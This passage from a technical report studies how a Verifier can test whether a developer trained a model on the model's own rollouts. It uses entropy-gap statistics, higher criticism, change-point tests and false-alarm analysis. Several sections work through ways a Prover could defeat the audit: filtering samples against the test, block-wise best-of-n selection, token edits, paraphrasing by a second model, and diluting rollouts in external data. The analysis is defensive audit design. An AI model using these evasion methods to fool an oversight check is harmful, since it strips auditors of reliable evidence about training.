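An AUROC of 0.02 means the detector separates the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. At a temperature of 1.1, the machine's texts were more surprising than the human ones. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold for high scores would fix Binoculars on text generated with a repetition penalty. It would not fix Fast-DetectGPT, whose scores for human and machine text overlapped almost completely.

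Replacing the scoring model with an average of all 37 adjusted versions of it brought small improvements for most settings but did not solve the problems with high temperatures and repetition penalties. Estimating the Prover's actual settings seems more promising for a Verifier, because an average spreads probability over many settings the Prover did not use.

A trained classifier had the same difficulty. Dubois and colleagues trained one on text sampled at temperatures below 1, and it was 63% accurate on text sampled at temperatures above 1. Training on a mixture of settings raised accuracy to at least 95% for every setting, but average accuracy fell to 72% when they replaced the human texts with news articles from a different source. A Verifier that trains a classifier on the checkpoint's samples should vary the settings used to generate them.

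### Filtering by reward

Unlike temperature and truncation, a filter leaves the probabilities unchanged and discards finished samples. Suppose the checkpoint generates 16,000 solutions and a grader keeps the best 1,000. If the test misses 1% of the checkpoint's samples, it would mistake about 160 of the 16,000 for external data. Even if the grader happened to keep all 160, they would make up only 16% of the remaining file.

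The same counting works for any filter. If it keeps a share $a$ of the samples, it cannot keep more misses than the model generated, so

$$\Pr(\text{miss} \mid \text{kept}) \le \frac{\Pr(\text{miss})}{a}$$

This bound describes the worst case. A grader that checks whether a program runs correctly does not select for a high entropy gap, so the miss rate should normally stay much closer to 1%.

A similar argument limits the total evidence that filtering can create against the checkpoint. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the checkpoint generates the text $y$, and let $s(y)$ be the probability that the filter keeps it. The probability of $y$ among the kept samples is

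$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y)\, s(y)}{a} \le \frac{P(y)}{a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} \le \ln \frac{1}{a}$$

The KL divergence of the kept samples from the checkpoint's output is the average of this logarithm, so it cannot exceed $\ln(1/a)$ either. This limit applies to the whole sample, whatever its length. With an acceptance rate of 1/16, it is 2.77 nats for both a 200-token solution and a 10,000-token reasoning trace. By contrast, a sibling model at a distance of 0.097 nats per token would produce about 19 nats of evidence in the solution and 970 in the trace.

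Filtering can still have a noticeable effect in short texts. Yuan and colleagues kept about 5 of every 100 solutions to grade-school problems, which allows an effect of up to 3.0 nats per solution. For a 100-token solution, that is 0.03 nats per token, about ten times the effect of an eight-update lag. But the effect on the entropy gap depends on how strongly correctness correlates with surprisal. If the reward and the standardised score had a correlation of 0.2, keeping the sixteenth of solutions with the highest reward would shift the average score by about 0.4, compared with the 2.33 needed to clear a solution.

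**Best-of-n.** A common form of filtering generates $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The acceptance rate is $1/n$, so the limit is $\ln n$, but a tighter one exists. Suppose that no two responses have the same reward and that each response is individually improbable. A random response's position in the reward ranking is then a number $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ has the density $n u^{n-1}$, and its KL divergence from a random response is

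$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this is about 1.84 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound.

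The true divergence can be far smaller than the formula gives when the reward has few possible values. In an example by Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the developer draws, while the formula grows without limit. The same numbers apply when a pass/fail grader scores an exercise that the model solves half the time. Choosing the best of 16 attempts then makes a failure very unlikely but does not favour any correct solution over another.

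Filtering by reward therefore makes the origin of a single solution only slightly harder to detect, but the effects add up across a file. With an acceptance rate of 1/16, a file of 5,000 solutions could contain up to about 14,000 nats of evidence against an exact match, five times as much as a lag of eight updates would produce. The tolerance for a whole file has to allow for this. To estimate the effect, the Verifier can generate new solutions with the checkpoint, grade them with the exercises' test programs, and measure how far the scores of the correct ones shift.

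### Filters aimed at the test

The bound on the miss rate becomes weak if the Prover knows the test and filters with it, keeping only the rollouts that pass as external. If the miss rate is $m$, the Prover has to generate about $1/m$ samples for each one it keeps, or about 100 at a miss rate of 1%. If the solutions must also be correct and the model solves a quarter of the exercises, this rises to about 400, assuming that correctness does not depend on the score.

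*DiFR* notes that checking only whether outputs fit a model's distribution leaves room for manipulation, because many different outputs pass the check.

This gives the Verifier a way to choose the miss rate. Suppose the Prover can afford to generate $c$ times as many samples as it trains on, and the Verifier wants no more than a share $f$ of them to pass. By the bound above, a miss rate of

$$m = \frac{f}{c}$$

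is low enough. If the Prover could afford 100 samples for each one it keeps and the Verifier accepts $f = 1\%$, the miss rate must be at most 1 in 10,000. Under the normal approximation, this raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.72.

A stricter threshold makes it harder for an honest Prover to clear its data. In the running example, nearly all external solutions with an expected gap of 0.8 nats would still pass, but at a gap of 0.3 nats the share that passes would fall from 69% to 19%. The normal approximation is also least reliable for events as rare as a miss at this threshold, so the Verifier should check the miss rate on fresh samples. Confirming a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 samples with no misses.

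A second statistic that the Prover does not know about is an easier defence. If the Prover keeps 1 in 100 samples to pass the entropy test, the bound still applies to every other test, so a hidden test with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would miss at most 1% of the kept samples. The kept samples' entropy scores may also look suspicious as a group, because samples chosen for exceeding 2.33 would average only about 2.67 and cluster just above the threshold, while the scores of real external solutions would probably vary much more.

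This assumes that the Prover discards whole solutions. It can generate much less text by selecting smaller pieces instead. Beirami and colleagues report that applying best-of-n to successive blocks of a response generally achieves a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with an $n$ about ten times smaller than for whole responses. Suppose a Prover generates a 200-token solution in ten blocks of 20 tokens, each time drawing four versions of the next block and keeping the one with the largest entropy gap. Under the normal approximation, the average score rises to about 3.3, and roughly 90% of the solutions exceed 2.33. The Prover generates four times as much text as it keeps, instead of 100 times as much.

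Much of the shift would resemble a temperature of about 1.2, so a Verifier that fits the temperature and then tests what remains would largely ignore the shift. The Verifier would also need to treat a fitted temperature of 1.2 as plausible for self-generated text. Otherwise, it would conclude for the wrong reason that the model didn't generate these solutions.

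## Mixing and editing self-generated samples

So far, each file has come from a single source, and the Prover has trained on its text unchanged. In practice, a developer might add a few thousand of its model's answers to a much larger purchased collection, or have another program rewrite them before training. Both practices weaken the likelihood test, whether or not the developer means to hide anything.

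### A small share of a large record

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the samples in a record is self-generated, and the Verifier draws $n$ samples at random. The probability that none of them is self-generated is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/\varepsilon$. If 1% of the record is self-generated, about 300 draws give a 95% chance of meeting at least one such sample. At 0.1% it takes about 3,000. The size of the record does not matter, but the draws must come from all of it, because 300 solutions from one file reveal nothing about the next.

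The Verifier also has to recognise self-generated samples when it draws them. Suppose its test wrongly flags 1% of external solutions. If 1% of the record is self-generated, 300 draws contain on average three self-generated solutions and three external ones that the test also flags. To distinguish this record from one with no self-generated text, with a 5% chance of error each way, the Verifier needs about 1,600 draws and must know the test's false-positive rate in advance.

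The Verifier can score every solution in a single file. Suppose the tutoring company's file has 5,000 solutions of 200 tokens, and 50 of them are self-generated. Earlier examples gave every external solution the same expected gap of 0.8 nats, but real ones would differ. Here, the measured gaps of external solutions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 nats and a standard deviation of either 0.2 or 0.4 nats. The Verifier suspects any solution with a standardised score below 2.33, or a gap below about 0.25 nats.

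| Spread of external gaps | External solutions under suspicion | Self-generated solutions under suspicion | Excess over a fully external file | Shift in the file's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 nats | 14 | 50 | 13 standard deviations | 2.8 standard errors |
| 0.4 nats | 413 | 50 | 2.3 standard deviations | 1.4 standard errors |

With the narrow spread, the Verifier can test solutions one by one, because almost four in five of the suspicious ones are self-generated. With the wide spread, only about one in nine is, so the Verifier can no longer identify particular solutions as self-generated, but it may still detect that too many are suspicious. The pooled average is the weakest of these measures here, because 50 solutions barely change the mean of 5,000.

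### Higher criticism

The Verifier doesn't know which threshold for counting suspicious solutions will show the largest excess, so a method called higher criticism tries them all. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) traces the method to the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed comparing the two numbers with a standardised score, which here is −0.43.

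Donoho and Jin take the largest such score over a range of significance levels. Each solution first gets a p-value, the probability that an external solution would have a gap at least as low. With $N$ solutions, the statistic is

$$\text{HC} = \max_{0 < \alpha \le \alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{N}\,\big(\text{share of p-values below } \alpha - \alpha\big)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is often one half. In the illustration with the wide spread, the best threshold raises the expected excess from 2.3 to about 2.8. This is still too low. For 5,000 tests, simulations in a later review by Donoho and Jin (2014), *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, put the 5% critical value at about 3.2, for a version that ignores the very smallest p-values. If 2% of the file were self-generated, the excess would be about 5.7 and the Verifier would probably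 notice.

The advantage is clearer in larger collections. The 2014 review simulates a million scores, of which 0.1% are shifted up by two standard deviations. No shifted score stands out, since the largest of a million ordinary scores is typically close to 5, and the average moves by only two standard errors. But about 233 ordinary scores should exceed 3.5, and the shifted ones add about 67, an excess of 4.4 standard deviations. In the simulations, the values of higher criticism with the shifted scores were well separated from the values without them.

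Theory gives a rough guide to which test to use. Donoho and Jin show that fewer than $\sqrt{N}$ unusual scores are too few to affect a sum noticeably. Below about $N^{1/4}$, looking only at the most extreme score works as well as higher criticism. In a file of 5,000 these limits are about 71 and 8 solutions, or 1.4% and 0.17%, and higher criticism is most useful between them. The limits hold exactly only for very large $N$ and normally distributed scores. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the results to other distributions and shows that higher criticism remains optimal under mild conditions. The theory also assumes independent scores, but tutors who follow the same template may produce similar gaps.

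There are also cases where the Verifier can detect that some solutions in a file are self-generated but cannot tell which ones. A positive result would then justify asking the Prover for more evidence about the file, but not making an accusation about any one solution.

### The missing baseline

Higher criticism and the pooled average both require the Verifier to know how external solutions score. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* points out that higher criticism was designed for a known null distribution, meaning the distribution of the ordinary scores. In genetics, where researchers often use it, theory gives at least an approximate distribution for genes unrelated to a disease. By contrast, the Verifier has no theory that predicts how the tutors' solutions should score, though it can use the checkpoint to calculate how the rare self-generated solutions should.

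A small error in the baseline can have a larger effect than a 1% share of self-generated text. In the illustration with the wide spread, suppose the true standard deviation of the external gaps is 0.42 nats and the Verifier assumes 0.40. A completely external file would then contain about 470 suspicious solutions where the Verifier expects 417. That is 53 more than expected, while a 1% share of self-generated text would add only 45. The average has the same problem, because a 1% share shifts it by 0.008 nats and a different mix of exercises could easily shift it by more.

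The Verifier might estimate the baseline from other text. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) argues that no single distribution of human writing exists, since a novelist, a schoolchild and a scientist working in a second language write differently. He contrasts the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, in which general detectors wrongly flagged many essays by non-native English speakers, with work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from one graduate admissions test and reported near-perfect accuracy with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers. A baseline should therefore come from the same kind of exercise and, if possible, the same tutors. It should also be large, because with only 200 reference solutions the Verifier cannot estimate a p-value much below 1 in 200, and rare samples are easiest to see in the tail.

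Alternatively, the Verifier can use the file as its own baseline. The 2014 review by Donoho and Jin does this for gene measurements, where the scores of irrelevant genes often differ from theory. They subtract the mean of all the scores from each score, divide by the standard deviation, and assume that the results are normally distributed for most genes. On data from leukaemia patients, this gave a p-value of about 0.00005. When they instead shuffled the data to estimate what higher criticism would give without any signal, the p-value was about 0.01. Both count as significant, but the second is 200 times larger.

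This method works only when the self-generated share is small. If half the file is self-generated, those solutions also affect the average and the spread, and if the whole file is, no solution stands out. The entropy gap avoids this problem because its expected value for self-generated text is known to be zero. Thousands of gaps tightly clustered around zero suggest self-generated text even without a baseline, although some external text can produce the same pattern.

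Testing whether the checkpoint generated the entire file also needs no baseline, but a small share of external text can make a mostly self-generated file fail. Suppose 90% of the million tokens are self-generated and 10% are external with a gap of 0.8 nats. The average gap is 0.08 nats, more than 50 standard errors from zero, so the Verifier would correctly reject the claim that the checkpoint generated everything. But it would be wrong to conclude that the file is external. The Verifier should therefore always examine the distribution of individual scores alongside a pooled test.

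### Mixtures within one document

A single solution can also have two sources. A tutor may write the first half and let the model finish it, or add an explanation to a program that the model generated. If half of a 200-token solution is self-generated with a gap of 0 and the other half is external with a gap of 0.8 nats, the overall gap is 0.4 nats, which is not useful evidence for either source.

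The martingale argument still applies to the tokens the model generated. For each of them, the expected value of surprisal minus entropy is zero given the preceding text, whoever wrote it. The Verifier can therefore track the running total of surprisal minus entropy along the document. This total fluctuates around a constant level in a self-generated passage and rises by about 0.8 nats per token in an external one.

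To look for a bend in this line, the Verifier can compare the average difference before and after each possible split point $k$:

$$C = \max_k \frac{|\bar D_{\text{before}} - \bar D_{\text{after}}|}{\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{N-k}}}$$

This is a change-point test. At the true split in the example, the numerator averages 0.8, the denominator is $1.5 \times \sqrt{0.02} = 0.21$, and the ratio is about 3.8. Because the test takes the largest of many ratios, its 5% critical value is about 3 instead of 1.96, provided the Verifier leaves out splits very close to the ends. The test would therefore detect most solutions like this one, but few in which the external passage is much shorter.

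Sliding windows are simpler for a document with several switches, such as a long reasoning trace with inserted notes. The Verifier computes the gap in each window of, say, 56 tokens. The standard error in such a window is 0.2 nats, so external text with a gap of 0.8 nats lies four standard errors from zero. A 10,000-token trace contains almost 180 separate windows and many more overlapping ones, so the threshold has to be stricter than for a single test. Windows of equal length also don't provide equal evidence, because a stretch of predictable code has little variance. It would be better to end each window when its total variance $\sum v_n$ reaches a fixed amount.

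Neither test requires another pass through the model, since the surprisals and entropies are already available. But neither solves the baseline problem, because an external program may contain standard passages, such as a list of imported libraries, with a gap near zero. A window that looks self-generated is therefore weak evidence unless such windows are unusually frequent or long.

A single passage can change how a detector of machine-written text classifies a whole document. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) took 200 news passages, found the human-written one that each detector rated most machine-like, and placed it in front of each of the other human passages. Accuracy fell for every detector, and for most of them the share of machine text caught at a 1% false alarm rate dropped considerably. Scoring the text in windows would at least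 show that the evidence came from the opening.

The training record also specifies which tokens counted towards the loss, so the Verifier only needs to test those. For example, if a tutor wrote the solution and the model's comments served only as context, the Prover did not train on self-generated text.

### Edited tokens

People often correct a model's output before using it. Suppose someone replaces a share $r$ of the tokens in a self-generated solution, and each replacement adds $D$ nats of surprisal on average. The entropy gap then rises by about

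$$\Delta G \approx rD$$

$D$ has to include the effect on later tokens, which the model generated after the original word and which may fit the replacement less well. A consistent change, such as renaming a variable throughout, raises surprisal mainly at its first occurrence, while isolated typing errors raise it every time. Edits can also raise the entropy of the following predictions, which offsets part of the increase in surprisal.

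If an editor replaces 5% of the 200 tokens and each replacement adds 4 nats, the gap rises by 0.2 nats. The external solutions in the running example have a gap of 0.8, so a Verifier that attributes every text with a gap below 0.4 to the checkpoint would still usually flag the edited text. The table shows how this changes with the amount of editing. The last column is for a Verifier that presumes a text is self-generated and clears it when its standardised score is above 2.33. Both columns assume that editing does not change the spread of the scores.

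| Tokens replaced | Rise in gap | Missed with a limit of 0.4 nats | Wrongly cleared at a score of 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 3% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.40 | 50% | 92% |
| 20% | 0.80 | nearly all | nearly all |

Longer texts help only if the Verifier keeps a fixed tolerance. At 2,000 tokens, the standard error is 0.034 nats. A solution with 5% of its tokens replaced then lies almost six standard errors below the limit of 0.4 nats, so the Verifier would practically always detect that it was self-generated. With a threshold of 2.33 standard errors, which is only 0.08 nats at this length, the Verifier would practically always conclude that the solution was not self-generated. The argument for tolerating slightly outdated checkpoints therefore also applies to edited text.

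The Verifier could also ignore the most surprising tenth of the positions and compare the rest with fresh samples trimmed the same way, since editing 5% of the tokens leaves the other 95% as the model generated them. This may help if external text differs from the checkpoint's output throughout. If the difference lies in a few surprising tokens, as it may if the text came from a closely related model, the Verifier would discard the evidence along with the edits.

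**Measured robustness.** Radvand and colleagues tested their entropy-gap method on edited texts from the *RAID* collection. Both human and machine texts were edited, so the edits could affect both false alarms and missed detections. As in the experiments on sampling settings, they used a small Falcon model in place of the unavailable generators. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that each of four detectors caught at a 5% false alarm rate. Originality is a commercial detector.

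| Edit | Entropy gap | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 79.6 | 73.6 | 85.0 |
| Alternative spellings | 80.6 | 78.2 | 71.6 | 83.6 |
| Misspellings | 79.8 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| Numbers swapped | 74.8 | 77.1 | 68.2 | 86.0 |
| Articles deleted | 74.4 | 74.3 | 64.7 | 71.4 |
| Upper and lower case swapped | 72.5 | 73.8 | 60.4 | 75.8 |
| Spaces added | 60.8 | 70.1 | 64.4 | 84.9 |
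| Synonyms swapped in | 48.6 | 43.5 | 34.0 | 96.5 |
| Paraphrase | 74.2 | 80.3 | 71.8 | 96.7 |

Most edits reduced the entropy gap's performance by less than ten percentage points. Extra spaces reduced it more, but software can remove them before scoring. Synonyms hurt all three methods based on token probabilities the most, as expected from the formula, because replacing the model's choice with a less expected word directly increases surprisal.

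Originality did better on the paraphrased and synonym-swapped texts than on the originals, probably because these edits leave marks that a trained classifier can learn. Detecting these edits would not help a Verifier much, because a tutoring company might use the same editing software on solutions its staff had written.

Editing can also change how detectors score external text, sometimes in an unexpected direction. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the average false alarm rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6%. Schnell observes that the essays looked more human after a machine had edited them. The detectors responded to how predictable the words were, and ChatGPT had chosen less predictable ones.

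### Paraphrase by a second model

A second model can rewrite the whole text instead of a few words. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model called DIPPER to do this. They trained it on novels with several English translations, treating two translators' versions of the same paragraph as paraphrases of each other. The user chooses how many words to change and how much to reorder the sentences.

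They had GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) continue Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens, then paraphrased each continuation once. The table shows the share of texts that two detectors caught at a 1% false alarm rate. The last column shows the share of paraphrases that an automatic measure judged to have roughly the same meaning as the original.

| Rewriting | DetectGPT | OpenAI's classifier | Meaning preserved |
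|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 21.6% | – |
| About 20% of words | 28.7% | 19.2% | 99.2% |
| About 40% of words | 15.4% | 17.8% | 98.4% |
| About 60% of words | 8.7% | 13.3% | 96.9% |
| About 60% of words, sentences reordered | 4.6% | 14.8% | 94.3% |

DetectGPT lost more than half its power at the mildest setting, a much larger drop than in the *RAID* results. The stricter false alarm rate is one possible reason. Another is that a detector with a substitute scoring model relies on features that many language models share, including the paraphrasing model. The likelihood test instead depends on one particular model's choice of words, which the paraphrase replaces, so the DetectGPT results are probably the better guide to how paraphrasing would affect it.

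When Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased news articles up to five times in a row, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252. Because 0.252 is far below 0.5, a two-sided test would recover part of the loss.

Their measurements of text quality give a rough idea of the effect on surprisal. The average perplexity of the machine texts under OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, rose from 5.2 to 7.7 after one paraphrase by DIPPER and to 8.7 after five. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser, it rose to 8.1 after one and 10.5 after five. Surprisal therefore rose by about 0.4 nats per token after one round and 0.5 to 0.7 after five. Entropy along the text probably rises too, so the gap between surprisal and entropy would grow by less. Still, a shift of this size would push many solutions past the 0.4-nat limit in the running example.

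If the checkpoint itself paraphrased the solution, the paraphrase would still be self-generated. The test would work if the Verifier scored the paraphrase with the prompt the checkpoint was given, which would include the original solution. Without that prompt, the missing-context problem would return and be severe.

Krishna and colleagues propose that a company store everything its model generates and check a text by searching the store for passages with a similar meaning. This can catch paraphrases, because they keep the meaning of the original. In a store of 15 million texts, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages, at a 1% false alarm rate. Sadasivan and colleagues reduced the method's accuracy to below 60% by paraphrasing the text repeatedly. They also showed that someone could get a person's own essay flagged as model-generated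 by asking the model to paraphrase it, which puts a near copy in the store.

The method works poorly for a Verifier. A Prover that hides its rollouts would also leave them out of the store. The Verifier could build its own store by running the checkpoint on the same exercises, but correct solutions to a programming exercise are similar in meaning no matter who wrote them, so the search would match solutions from other sources almost as often as paraphrased rollouts.

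### The total-variation bound and the reply

Sadasivan and colleagues also asked how well any detector could do. The total variation distance between two sources, TV, is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to every possible text. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. For any test, the false alarm and miss rates add up to at least $1 - \text{TV}$. At a false alarm rate of $x$, the test can therefore catch at most a share $x + \text{TV}$ of the texts it is looking for, and never more than all of them. Adding this up over all false alarm rates gives

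$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(x + \text{TV},\, 1)\, dx = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a distance of at least 0.55. To catch 90% of machine texts at a 1% false alarm rate, the distance must be at least 0.89.

Varshney and colleagues argued in 2020 that better language models are harder to detect because their KL divergence from human writing is smaller. Sadasivan and colleagues predict that total variation also shrinks as models improve. They found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human web text, though they could measure this only after collapsing the vocabulary into five groups of tokens. This trend matters less to a Verifier, which compares the checkpoint with whatever source the Prover declares. Reinforcement learning may also move the checkpoint away from human writing.

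The bound is more relevant to rewriting. If the same program rewrites both the checkpoint's solutions and the tutors', the distance between the two sources may shrink but cannot grow, because rewriting adds no information about which source the original came from. An honest company that runs all its material through an editing program can therefore make its own solutions harder to clear.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the bound applies to one text at a time. If a detector sees $n$ independent texts from the same source, the total variation (TV) distance between the two sources' distributions over such collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows, unless the sources are identical. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the distance for a single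 text. At a distance of 0.1, the best AUROC for one text is about 0.6, but a few hundred texts should make detection nearly certain.

In one set of experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing with a small model that works sentence by sentence lowered the performance of OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector by about 15%, but accuracy still improved with length. DIPPER rewrites whole paragraphs, so it might have lowered performance more.

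Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens when two sources become more similar, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence the remaining difference can provide. In practice, detection depends on whether the inspector can get more text. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) contrasts a suspected social media bot, which keeps posting, with a single student essay.

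A file of 5,000 solutions gives the Verifier plenty of text, but the Verifier cannot assume, as the reply does, that all of it has the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues allow texts on the same topic to depend on one another, but their theorem still requires one source for the whole collection. If only a share $\varepsilon$ of the file is self-generated, the distance per solution between a mixed file and a fully external one is $\varepsilon \times \text{TV}$. By their formula, a share of 1% multiplies the number of solutions needed by 10,000, which is the worst case. When single solutions are easy to recognise, the number grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, as in the rule of 300 draws. Paraphrasing makes single solutions hard to recognise, so a record that combines it with mixing comes closer to the worst case. Both calculations also assume that the Verifier knows the distribution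 of external text.

### What rewriting costs in training

When a Prover rewrites its rollouts, the resulting text comes from two models combined, so filtering is no longer equivalent to a policy gradient. Training on this text pulls the checkpoint towards the second model's wording, whether or not the solution was correct.

As shown in the discussion of filtering, keeping one sample in 16 can shift the distribution of the kept samples by at most 2.77 nats per solution. Replacing 5% of the tokens in a 200-token solution at 4 nats each adds about 40 nats of surprisal. By this measure, far more of what the model has to learn would come from the edits than from the reward. The model might still learn the task well, since it may pick up the new wording quickly and benefit from the solutions. But the edits the Prover makes to disguise the samples also add a training signal unrelated to success.

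Training on edited samples probably does substantial harm in online reinforcement learning. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, uncorrected runs failed at mismatches well below the edited example's 0.2 nats per token. Importance sampling could in theory correct the mismatch, but it requires the probability of each rewritten text, which is hard to compute because many different originals could have led to the same rewrite. Methods that learn from failures also risk the kind of collapse that Sheng and colleagues saw in their replays.

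Supervised training on the correct solutions should be affected much less. Yuan and colleagues improved a model with other models' filtered solutions, and Sheng and colleagues successfully trained a small model on a larger one's rollouts. A file of rewritten rollouts would probably work similarly. But the Prover would then lose the benefits of fresh samples and learning from failures, the two advantages GRPO had in Chaudhry's comparison.

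These are inferences from related experiments. Krishna, Sadasivan and their colleagues measured whether paraphrases kept their meaning and read well, but not how much a model learns from them. Sadasivan and colleagues found that accuracy on a question-answering test stayed between 95.5% and 97% after paraphrasing, compared with 97% before. Changes that are harmless in prose may break a program or a proof, so a developer who rewrote code would have to rerun the tests and discard whatever no longer worked. The second model would also have to generate about as much text as the file contains, and the Prover would need to account for that computation under a system like Shavit's.

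How much evidence survives depends on what the second model receives. If it receives the full rollout and changes a few phrases, most of the checkpoint's word choices remain and the test may still work. If it receives only an outline, the approach comes from the rollout, but almost none of the tokens do. If it receives only the exercise, nothing in its solution comes from the rollout, so external is the correct classification.

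## False alarms and the running of an audit

Editing and paraphrasing make a test miss self-generated text. An audit can also wrongly accuse an honest Prover, because several ordinary kinds of external data have an entropy gap near zero. A stricter threshold removes only some of these false alarms.

### Honest data that looks self-generated

**Memorised text.** Short passages that the checkpoint has memorised can look self-generated. Suppose it gives each correct token of a passage a probability of 99% and divides the remaining 1% equally among ten others. The surprisal is then about 0.01 nats per token and the entropy about 0.08, a gap of only −0.07. Over 200 tokens the standardised score is about −1.4, which is typical of the checkpoint's own output. A checkpoint that started this passage would reproduce all 200 tokens 13% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens the score falls to −3.2, because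 the checkpoint would almost certainly have departed from the passage by then. A two-sided test would then reject the passage as too predictable, as it would the passage from *Alice in Wonderland*.

The same problem arises when a developer goes through its data more than once. Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model for two epochs and saw the jump in memorisation in both, but by the second epoch the preceding checkpoint has already been trained on every text. The Verifier should therefore score each text under the checkpoint that preceded its first use. It can find exact repeats by their hashes, but not near-copies, because changing even one comma changes the hash.

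For *OLMo-Detect*, a benchmark for testing whether a model trained on a given text, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) needed texts that the open OLMo 2 models had not been trained on. They indexed the models' full training data, looked up every run of 13 consecutive tokens in each candidate text, and rejected the candidate if 20% or more of these runs appeared in the index. A Verifier could index the committed record in the same way and set aside flagged texts that mostly repeat earlier ones. Rollouts would not escape scoring this way, because the earlier copy is also in the record and the Verifier can score it.

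**Boilerplate and simple code.** Licence notices, lists of imported libraries and standard loops have almost no surprisal or entropy, whoever wrote them, so the gap between the two is near zero. The variance is near zero too, so the Verifier can add up the variances $v_n$ and give no verdict when the total is below a fixed minimum.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training, and corrected the results for the errors of their two detectors. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 33% for English-only pages, about 6% on .gov and .edu sites, and almost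 30% on .com sites.

A Prover that trains on a recent crawl therefore trains on a lot of machine-written text, even if it generated none for training. Much of this text comes from other companies' models, but some comes from the Prover's own products. If, hypothetically, the Prover's assistants wrote a fifth of the machine-written pages, then close to 5% of the crawl would come from earlier versions of the model or others in its family. The test would flag fewer pages than that, because the prompts are missing and people have edited some of the text. A stricter threshold would not remove the remaining flags, since these pages are typical of the model's family. Dates are more useful, because a checkpoint cannot have written a page that appears in a public snapshot from before the Prover saved the checkpoint.

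**Declared synthetic data.** A Prover may declare that version 2 of its model rewrote some of the documents used to train version 3. If version 3 started from version 2's weights, the gap will be near zero at the start of training, because the preceding checkpoint is the declared generator. This result correctly identifies the source, and it leads to a false alarm only if the Verifier treats the documents as hidden rollouts. The Verifier can check the declaration by comparing surprisal across checkpoints, as described earlier, which should point to version 2.

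### A million documents

Suppose a test has a false alarm rate of 1% and the record contains a million documents that the model did not generate. The test flags 10,000 of them. If the record also contains 1,000 self-generated documents and the test catches every one, only one flag in eleven is correct. At ten minutes per flag, an inspector would need about 1,800 hours to check them all, roughly a working year.

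The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain. Visokay and colleagues set their detectors' thresholds to give 1% false alarms on human text from benchmarks, then ran the detectors on web pages from before 2022. Their main detector, a trained classifier called Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages in English and another language. At a rate of 4.5%, a million documents would produce 45,000 flags. A Verifier that measures its own false alarm rate on old text should first use the index to exclude any text the model has trained on.

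In the illustration below, the million external documents have measured gaps averaging 0.8 nats with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the 1,000 self-generated ones have an average gap of zero. All documents have 200 tokens except in the last row, and the tokens vary as in the running example.

| Rule for flagging a document | False flags | Self-generated documents caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarm rate | 10,000 | 999 |
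| Bonferroni correction at 5% | 0.05 on average | 6 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% | 70 | 640 |
| 1% miss rate | 2,800 | 990 |
| 1% miss rate, 2,000 tokens per document | 15 | 990 |

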